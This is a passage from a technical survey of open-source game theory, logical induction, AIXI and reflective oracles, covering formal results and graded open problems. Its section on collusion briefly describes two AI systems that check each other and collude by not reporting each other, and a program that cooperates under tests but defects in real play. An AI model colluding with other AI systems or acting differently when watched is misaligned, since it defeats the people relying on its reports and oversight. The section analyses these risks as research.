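The November paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, is by Colomban Duclaux and five colleagues. Their system S is PA with two extra constants, c for cooperate and d for defect. One new axiom makes one of the constants 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

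Critch assumed that S can verify a proof of length ℓ with a proof of length proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 instead. This is enough for DupocBot, because the argument needs the bound only for proofs whose length is at most a power of log k. The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months, following a design by the human authors. A reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library has to check ten definitions.

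The paper's main new result is about DupocBot against CupodBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Because DupocBot is unexploitable, this would follow if the two programs had to take opposite actions. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but that symmetry does not guarantee opposite actions. As Critch and colleagues pointed out, exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the checker represents C as 0 and D as 1, a claim about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the mirror-image claim about defection.

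In S the symmetry is exact, so the argument works:

1. Exchange c and d throughout a proof. The axioms of PA don't mention them, and S includes the new axiom in both orders, so the result is still a proof and has the same length.
2. A sentence therefore has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its mirror image does.
3. If two programs play each other, their mirror images search for mirror-image proofs, succeed or fail together with them, and take the opposite actions.
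4. The mirror images of DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) are the same two programs in the other order, so the two must take opposite actions.
5. DupocBot(k) is unexploitable, so it defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates, for every k.

A sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and exchanging c and d does not change an ordinary numeral. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by an expression that can contain c and d, so that the exchange turns a program's name into the name of the program's mirror image.

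This settles the question for a proof system designed to have the symmetry. The original question did not specify a proof system, and there is still no proof for one that fixes C as 0 and D as 1. The general question needs a choice of definition (grade 2).

### Vacuous conditions and failed searches

Another of the 2022 programs, DIMCID(k), defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every program, including CooperateBot, with which its designers stated it would cooperate. In formal logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended by one step into a proof of the condition that makes it defect. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that it does defect. The designers presumably meant what the opponent would do if DIMCID cooperated, which the logical "if" does not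 express. The result also answers another open problem from 2022 by showing that DIMCID and DupocBot defect against each other, since DupocBot can never find a proof that DIMCID cooperates.

The Lean development settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether one program can find a short proof that another program's search fails. For example, CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(k) it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) will cooperate.

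When a bounded search fails, S can always prove that it fails by checking every candidate, but the proof may be longer than k. If DupocBot(k) found a proof that fits within k symbols, S could also prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of about k symbols ends in a contradiction. A proof of this kind of statement for length n needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot's proof fits, the two programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot exploits CupodTrollBot.

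The same difficulty affects CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, so does my opponent". Its game against CupodBot was an open problem in 2022, and all three outcomes considered then are still possible. Duclaux and colleagues also built a length-limited PrudentBot, which had also been an open problem. Whether two copies of it cooperate depends on the same kind of proof. The original PrudentBot could use a stronger theory, but in the length-limited version the extra proof has to fit within the same limit k.

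### Collusion and partial transparency

Cooperation between programs can be bad for the people who run them. Suppose a company uses two AI systems to check each other's work, and each gains by reporting the other. They are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means that neither reports the other. The theorems apply to this case too, and Levine warns that humans may be unable to detect such collusion.

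Real AI systems can rarely read each other completely, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information. Each program in their experiments receives a probability distribution over eight possible opponents. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a measure of caution. Transparency, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. At each level of transparency, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common.

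Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and information about how opponents behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at transparency 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about similarity of code. With α = 1, cooperation required full transparency.

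These figures assume that the undecided proof searches fail. If the searches succeed, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The figures also come from eight small hand-written programs, so they are at most a reason to run similar experiments on language models.

Another theorem in the same paper depends less on the choice of programs. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. The opponent can't respond to a change it can't see, so the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Someone who wants to prevent collusion could therefore try to limit what AI systems learn about each other. The theorem also explains why black-box tests may not be enough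 to sustain desirable cooperation, because a program that can tell a test from the real game can cooperate in the test and defect in the real game.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also run its opponent instead of proving things about it, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. εGroundedFairBot avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about 1/ε levels on average. Every level above copies that result, so both programs cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists this program alongside DupocBot and PrudentBot as one whose copies cooperate in equilibrium. With the payoffs above, a player who always defects against it earns 1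 + 2ε on average, which is less than 2 if ε is below ½.

Levine reports that proponents of simulation argue it is more robust and less mind-bending than Löb's theorem. They also argue that it takes less computation, since searching all proofs takes time exponential in their length. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, in which case two DupocBots finish almost at once. This helps only when the programs' designers have foreseen the opponent. DupocBot is also safer against DefectBot, which can never exploit it but exploits εGroundedFairBot with probability ε.

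### Open questions

MAIS-01 asks how much longer a proof gets when it goes through Löb's theorem. Fix a proof system S, a coding of its sentences as numbers, and the provability operator □ that goes with them. Write |P| for the length of a sentence P. The problem is to determine the least function F for which the following holds for all k and P:

If S proves □P → P in at most k symbols, then S proves P in at most F(k, |P|) symbols.

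Levine asks in particular for a polynomial bound with explicit constants in one standard system, and for an explicit k above which two length-limited FairBots cooperate. Another question is whether that threshold grows polynomially with program length.

The problem needs a choice of definition (grade 2), because its answer depends on details the statement leaves open. If S writes numbers in unary, DupocBot(k) needs k symbols to state its own limit. If S allows abbreviations, proofs can be much shorter. Counting lines instead of symbols would allow infinitely many proofs of a given length, so a bounded search might never end. The problem also needs a definition of "determine" F, because for any k and any length of P there are only finitely many sentences and short proofs to check, so a brute-force search would technically determine F.

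The system that Duclaux and colleagues formalised settles most of these choices. For their S, "F is at most some polynomial in k and |P|" is ready as stated (grade 1). It is probably true, because the step that adds the most length to the ten-step proof of Löb's theorem seems to be the one that turns a proof of ψ into a proof that ψ has a proof, and their degree-16 bound covers that step.

Another grade 1 question for the same system is whether DupocBot(10¹²) cooperates with its copy. The theorem covers all sufficiently large k but doesn't establish whether 10¹² is large enough. The degree-16 bound is little help, because (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 10³², even ignoring constants. The true threshold could be far lower. An answer would show whether this kind of cooperation requires infeasibly long proofs.

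The question of whether DupocBot(k) cooperates with CupodTrollBot(k) for all large k is also grade 1, and every term already has a Lean definition. A proof of cooperation would settle the open question about short consistency proofs, so it may be very hard to find.

Critch and colleagues ask under what conditions a population containing DupocBots will evolve until every program rewards cooperation it can verify. This problem is grade 2 because someone must choose the available programs and the rule by which they spread. In the eight-program simulations with full transparency, every population reached full cooperation. DupocBot was the only survivor in some populations, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

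Critch and colleagues also conjecture that Löb's theorem has a more natural proof, which would refer to itself as a whole instead of using the sentence ψ. The proof would begin "this proof is a proof of φ", conclude □φ, and then use □φ → φ to reach φ. The conjecture is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because they give only an intuitive template and do not define when a proof refers to itself in this way.

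## Logical induction and belief about unproved statements

FairBot's choice depends on whether its search finds a proof. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about what that program will do before any proof is available. The program's code fixes its output, so the agent is uncertain because it hasn't done the computation, not because it lacks facts about the outside world. This is called logical uncertainty.

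Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain whether the digit is a 7.

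A standard argument for those laws is that if a person's probabilities break them, a bookmaker can offer bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss (a "Dutch book"). But a bookmaker can do this by knowing just one logical fact that the person doesn't, so only someone who knows all of logic is completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require their reasoner to withstand only betting strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n.

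### The logical induction criterion

The definition uses four notions:

- A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains the theorems known on day n. In the standard example, these are the theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters.
- A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, …, each of which gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so Pₙ(φ) acts as the reasoner's probability for φ on day n.
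- A polynomial-time trader is a program that writes out a strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy fixes how many shares of finitely many sentences to buy or sell at that day's prices, as a continuous function of all prices up to and including that day's.
- A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that makes everything in Dₙ true and respects "and", "or" and "not".

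A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus what its shares are worth in that world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

For example, suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. The market prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5.

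| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Only φ is true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only ψ is true | $10 | +$5 |
| Both are true | $20 | +$15 |
| Neither is true | $0 | −$5 |

The last world stops being plausible once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ". From then on the trader is at least $5 ahead in every plausible world, although PA may never prove or disprove either sentence. If the prices stay where they are, the trader can exploit the market by repeating the purchase every day, using a strategy that doesn't depend on what φ and ψ mean.

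### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. List all polynomial-time traders, by running every program under every polynomial time limit. Trader k starts trading on day k.
2. For each trader k and each budget of b dollars, make a copy that scales down its trades so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
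3. Give each copy the weight 2^(−k−b) and add them all up. The result is a single large trader, the "trading firm". With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 between them.
4. Each day, find prices at which the firm's trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The firm's total gain is then less than $1, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any polynomial-time trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. That copy has a fixed weight in the firm and the other copies lose at most $2, so the firm would also exploit the market, which is a contradiction.

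In step 4, the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. It says that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The map here takes any trial prices, adds to each one the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (a negative number if it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The firm's strategy is continuous, so this map has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the firm buys a sentence only if its price is already $1 and sells only if its price is already $0, since otherwise the price would move, and neither trade can make money. For instance, if the firm would buy 0.7 − p shares of some sentence at price p, the fixed point is p = 0.7, where it doesn't trade. The exact fixed point may not be rational, so the algorithm searches through rational prices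 until it finds some that are close enough.

Logical induction requires each trader's strategy to be a continuous function of prices. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader with a discontinuous strategy could buy χₙ below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, and would profit at every possible price. A continuous strategy can't do this, because between buying and selling it must pass through a price at which it does neither.

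### What follows from the criterion

Every price in a logical inductor converges. Suppose the price of φ fell below 40 cents infinitely often and also rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60 cents. It would make at least 20 cents per cycle and never risk more than 40 cents, so it would exploit the market. No trader exploits a logical inductor, so this can't happen. In the full proof, the trader buys and sells gradually to keep its strategy continuous.

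Most of the other proofs have the same form. The limiting prices, P∞, are a coherent probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. Theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and sentences the theory can't decide get something in between. An inductor over PA therefore gives "PA is consistent" a limiting probability below 1. But for any computable function f, the probability it gives on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1.

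A program can eventually assign probability 1 to every theorem just by listing proofs, but a logical inductor learns to believe theorems before their proofs are found. If a program can write down the theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the inductor kept underpricing these theorems, a trader could exploit it by repeatedly buying one and waiting for its proof before buying the next. For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general. The inductor learns by day n to expect one of these outputs on the nth input, even if running the program on that input would take far longer.

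When a sequence of sentences has no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the inductor learns how often the sentences are true and assigns probabilities to match. For example, it gives about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if such digits are hard to predict. It is also calibrated, so about 80% of the sentences to which it assigns probabilities near 80% are true, provided that this proportion converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence where the proportion may not converge. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of π decides the truth of each whole block. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but after a long block of true sentences the inductor looks badly calibrated.

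An inductor can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Its probability for φₙ on day n approaches the probability it expects to give φₙ on a later day, so in the limit it doesn't expect that probability to rise or fall. Roughly speaking, its probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will be above p, is at least p. An exact rule of this kind failed for the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues because of the sentence "my probability is below ½". A logical inductor avoids the problem because the condition "above p" takes effect gradually as the later probability rises past p. The inductor gives the paradoxical sentence a probability near 0 given that its later probability will be exactly ½, but about ½ given only that its later probability will be extremely close to ½.

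A logical inductor's self-trust doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle for an agent that acts only on proofs. The inductor trusts its own later beliefs only in the limit, whereas an agent that builds a successor needs to trust a particular set of actions by a particular date.

### Rates, running time and decisions

All these guarantees start to hold after some unspecified day. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices for the first billion days were all changed to zero, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion.

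There is also no general way to compute when the guarantees begin. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any error ε and compute a deadline after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. Then a program could decide whether φ is provable in PA by searching in parallel for a proof and for an ε and a day past the deadline on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA.

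The algorithm limits how much money a trader can make before the market corrects its prices, but the limit doubles with each successive trader. The firm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a $1 budget, that is $6,144 for trader 10 and about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for trader 100. If only trader 100 can detect some pattern, the market may misprice it for longer than anyone could wait.

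A logical inductor also can't run in polynomial time. If it did, a polynomial-time trader could compute the price of χₙ before trading and so know whether χₙ was true. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on each trade by buying χₙ when it was true and selling it when it was false, and it could limit its risk by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two further gaps in the theory, which gives neither upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do nor effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task.

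A logical inductor also does not choose actions or decide which questions to think about. If an agent can prove that it won't take some action, the inductor's estimate of that action's consequences may be worthless. The probability of an outcome φ given an action ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Once the deductive process has refuted ψ, shares in both are worth nothing. The inductor can then give ψ a tiny price and "φ and ψ" a third of that price, or two thirds, without any trader being able to exploit it, so the logical induction criterion allows any conditional probability.

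### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar ideas to choices. Roughly, it requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow the ones whose predictions of high reward hold up. Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between 40 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is even. One hypothesis might recommend the bet and predict an average reward of 50 cents. The agent tests it by taking the bet from time to time, and if the prediction holds up, the agent can't keep choosing the 40 cents.

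An agent like this learns about an option by choosing it, so it doesn't have to reason about actions that it can prove it won't take. But this requires the choice to recur. In the earlier example of two doors and no way back, the agent can lose everything in a single test. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can converge to when they interact. Folk theorems in game theory usually allow a wide range of outcomes, so this kind of rationality probably doesn't guarantee cooperation by itself.

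### A weaker criterion

The logical induction criterion rules out some prices that look ideal. For example, a trader could exploit a market that quoted the limiting prices P∞ from the first day, if a program could compute them (none can). Such a market prices every theorem correctly, and it prices every refutable sentence at zero, even before the deductive process has refuted it. On day n, the trader takes n free shares in the false equation 1 + 1 + … + 1 = 0, with n ones on the left. The equation is too long to appear in any theorem whose proof has at most n characters, so it is true in some plausible world, where the trader is worth at least $n. The trader exploits the market because this value grows without bound while the trader never pays anything.

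Abram Demski finds this puzzling but not damaging. Demski has described unpublished work, for which Sam Eisenstat did most of the proof, on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. As Demski recalls the result, any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. If that is right, the choice between the two criteria matters little, since a method that works for only one deductive process may just have the answers built in.

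### Open questions

Some of the hoped-for properties, including the general rate, are already known to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and become certain of every universal statement as it sees more true instances.

It is not known how much more computing time a logical inductor needs than the traders that must not be able to exploit it. One precise version of the question is whether some logical inductor for the standard deductive process over PA can print all its nonzero prices for day n within 2^p(n) steps, for some polynomial p. This version is ready as stated (grade 1). The published algorithm doesn't settle it, because its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and prices. Even a positive answer would not make logical induction practical.

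Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest studying the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence. This problem still needs a choice of definition (grade 2). No computable rate covers every provable sentence, so a formal statement has to specify a narrower class of sentences and a way to measure error. A good bound would do more for applications than any other result here, because it would show how long convergence takes rather than only that it happens eventually.

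Demski and Eisenstat's theorem is also grade 2. There is more than one way to weaken the criterion, for example by counting profits only in worlds that the whole theory allows, and Demski thinks the theorem may need further technical assumptions. With a written definition of the weakened criterion, the theorem would be a natural task for a prover.

One open question is what a reasoner should believe about the consequences of a statement it has refuted. Mathematicians could say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, and Garrabrant and colleagues think an inductor's prices before the refutation are probably reasonable too, but they have no theorem showing this. The question is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because there is no accepted definition of a correct answer. Of the questions in this section, it matters most for decisions, since an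 agent that can predict its own choice faces it every time it considers an alternative.

Two more of their questions are grade 3. One is how to direct a reasoner's effort "as efficiently as possible" towards the sentences that matter for a decision. Bounded inductive rationality gives a standard for the decisions themselves, but the quoted phrase still needs a definition. The other is how a new theory should gain credit from old evidence, as general relativity did by explaining a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. An inductor finds new patterns in old data only by trying every efficient method in turn, and nobody has defined what a better way to invent theories would be.

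Garrabrant and colleagues also ask whether a simplified version of logical induction, with approximate prices and a limited set of simple traders, would learn logical patterns well in practice. Answering this requires an experiment, so a prover can't do it.

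## Universal AI, reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem

Unlike a logical inductor, which only makes predictions, AIXI also acts. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined this idealised agent in 2000. AIXI assumes only that some program generates its environment, and it gives every such program some weight. Realizability is therefore a mild assumption for a single agent, but it fails when the environment contains a second AIXI.

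### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

AIXI's beliefs build on a prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Take a universal machine U, which can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over the bit strings p that make U print output beginning with x, excluding extensions of other such strings, and |p| is the length of p. Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayesian mixture that gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. No program can compute M exactly, because some inputs leave U running forever without printing anything more. M is only lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below but can't determine how close the approximation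 is.

With these weights, the earlier bound log(1/w(μ)) on total prediction error is K(μ) bits. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two machines, so the choice of machine matters little for prediction.

AIXI uses the same weights for environments that respond to actions, which gives a mixture ξ. Let V(h) be the most discounted reward the agent can expect after a history h that ends just before step t. Then

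V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) [γₜr + V(hae)]

where e is the next percept (an observation with a reward r between 0 and 1), γₜ is the discount weight of step t, and hae is the history extended by a and e. AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. This covers only the policy it follows, so it may never learn what other actions would have earned.

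### Priors that make AIXI fail

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of universal machine can ruin AIXI's decisions, although it hardly affects predictions. Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any chosen policy.

1. Pick a computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε.
2. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and pays 0 for ever after the first deviation.
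3. Use the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every environment in the class positive weight, so it is still a universal prior.
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions. No evidence can shift their relative weights, and the agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
5. A deviation therefore earns at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as π promises more than ε, AIXI follows π.

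With ε = 0.001, the agent assigns 99.9% probability to any deviation leading to permanent zero reward, and it never tests this belief. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior then does worse than random guessing. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because later rewards don't affect its choices.

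This undermines claims that AIXI is optimal. One was that AIXI gets the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence, a policy's expected reward under a universal prior. But an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure is defined with another, and for some machines a policy that always does nothing scores close to the maximum. Another claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, because for any rival, some environment leads both policies to a point where they act differently, then gives the first a reward of 1 for ever and the rival 0 for ever.

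Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine, which is needed for the obvious remedy of allowing only natural ones. Requiring short translators to and from a reference machine doesn't exclude simple dogmas, since for ε = 0.001, translating from the reference machine to the dogmatic one takes only ten bits. Someone would also have to choose the reference machine.

A different remedy is to add exploration. The BayesExp policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its average shortfall against the best policy tends to zero in every environment in the class. To achieve this, it must try actions that it believes are probably disastrous. The criterion also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that enters an inescapable trap can still satisfy it.

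### The grain of truth problem

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game end up playing approximately an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a "grain of truth".

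The condition is easy to meet in small cases. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the list of strategies contains, for each n, the strategy that cooperates until step n or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Suppose it also contains the strategy that defects only after the opponent does. Whatever prior a player has over this list, the best response is also on the list. If the list also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may not be on it.

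AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. Its hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, but AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not among them. Adding such environments changes the mixture, and environments containing the new mixture's optimal policy may again be missing.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies P and games G that avoids this. For every player, every game in G and every choice of the others' policies from P, two things must hold:

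- The player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment.
- Some policy that is optimal under those beliefs belongs to P.

Infra-Bayesian learning deals with a missing truth differently, by using credal sets (convex sets of distributions) as beliefs.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number from 0 to 1 and M is a program that can flip coins and call the oracle, and that halts with output 0 or 1 with probability 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every query:

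- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of answering 1.

Separate calls are independent. For programs that might not halt, the oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, it may give either answer.

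Because the oracle is allowed to randomise, it avoids a liar paradox like that of the sentence "my probability is below ½". Suppose M asks the oracle about (M, ½) and outputs the opposite of the answer. As with that sentence, only one value is consistent, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability exactly ½.

The existence proof finds a fixed point, much as logical induction does when it sets prices.

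1. A candidate assigns each query a number Q(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1, and each program a number E(M), the probability that it outputs 1.
2. An update of the candidate sets Q(M, p) to 1 if E(M) > p, to 0 if E(M) < p, and to anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
3. The update also recalculates E(M) by running M for one step. If M flips a coin, the new value is the average of E over the two programs that could result. If M calls the oracle, the average is weighted by Q. If M halts, the new value is its output.
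4. The permitted updates of any candidate form a non-empty convex set, and a limit of permitted updates is a permitted update of the limit. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then supplies a candidate that is one of its own permitted updates.
5. At that fixed point, Q describes a reflective oracle.

Step 4 needs the freedom to randomise, because the set containing only 0 and 1 is not convex.

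### Matching pennies

Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, no outcome is consistent, because the loser would have switched.

Both players now have the same reflective oracle. Each player builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (u(heads) − u(tails) + 1)/2, where u is the expected payoff of each choice. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, and shows heads if the answer is 1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two players show heads.

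For player 1, u(heads) = p₂ and u(tails) = 1 − p₂, so player 1's program outputs 1 with probability p₂. Player 2's program does so with probability 1 − p₁. Player 1 therefore always shows heads if p₂ > ½ and tails if p₂ < ½, while player 2 always shows tails if p₁ > ½ and heads if p₁ < ½. If p₂ were above ½, then p₁ would be 1, which would make p₂ equal to 0. A similar contradiction rules out p₂ below ½, so p₂ = ½, and then p₁ must also be ½. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to queries where the two choices tie, not from an instruction to randomise in either program.

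Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. If a game has several equilibria, which one they play depends on the oracle. Unlike two copies of FairBot, which cooperate, these agents both defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own.

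### A class that contains its own best agents

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extended this from single moves to whole histories. Its class of environments contains every environment that a probabilistic program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can generate. If a program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs.

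The class contains its own Bayesian mixture, because a program with the oracle can approximate the mixture from below and the oracle assigns the remaining probability. The class also contains an optimal policy for each of its environments. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any precision but can't determine whether two values are exactly equal, so it compares them with the query from matching pennies. If the values are tied, either action is optimal. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore a program with the oracle, and so is any computable game that contains several such agents.

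No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to it. The program searches a tree of partial oracles, where those at level k cover the first k queries to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. It can check each one for consistency in finite time, and it backtracks when it reaches a dead end. It gives no indication of when a guess has become accurate, so the result doesn't provide a usable algorithm.

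A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players of matching pennies have dogmatic priors. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 2 wins only a third of the rounds. It could win every round by playing differently, but it expects that any deviation would bring zero reward forever.

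Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, then draws again. Eventually it draws an environment in which the threat is empty, and tests the threat. If every player does this in any computable game, then for any ε > 0 the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to 1. But this doesn't guarantee cooperation. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

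### What the 2025 papers add

The 2016 paper did not fully prove that its class meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) supply the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a strategy in the class that gives every other strategy in it at least a fixed fraction of its probability. A player who models each opponent with this strategy has a grain of truth. They also correct the 2016 claim that players must know that their opponents are Bayesian, and extend the oracles from binary outputs to any finite set of symbols.

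Earlier impossibility theorems that seemed to rule this out don't apply to the oracle class, because it violates their assumptions. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that always picks moves the random one was reasonably likely to make. Some strategies in the oracle class use the oracle's randomness in a way that no deterministic member can follow. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem adds a random real number to each payoff, so that players are almost never exactly indifferent and don't randomise. The oracle class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs.

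The result assumes that all players share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real agents, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. Their theorem about Thompson sampling also requires prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program with access to the oracle can estimate. Solomonoff's weights sum to less than 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

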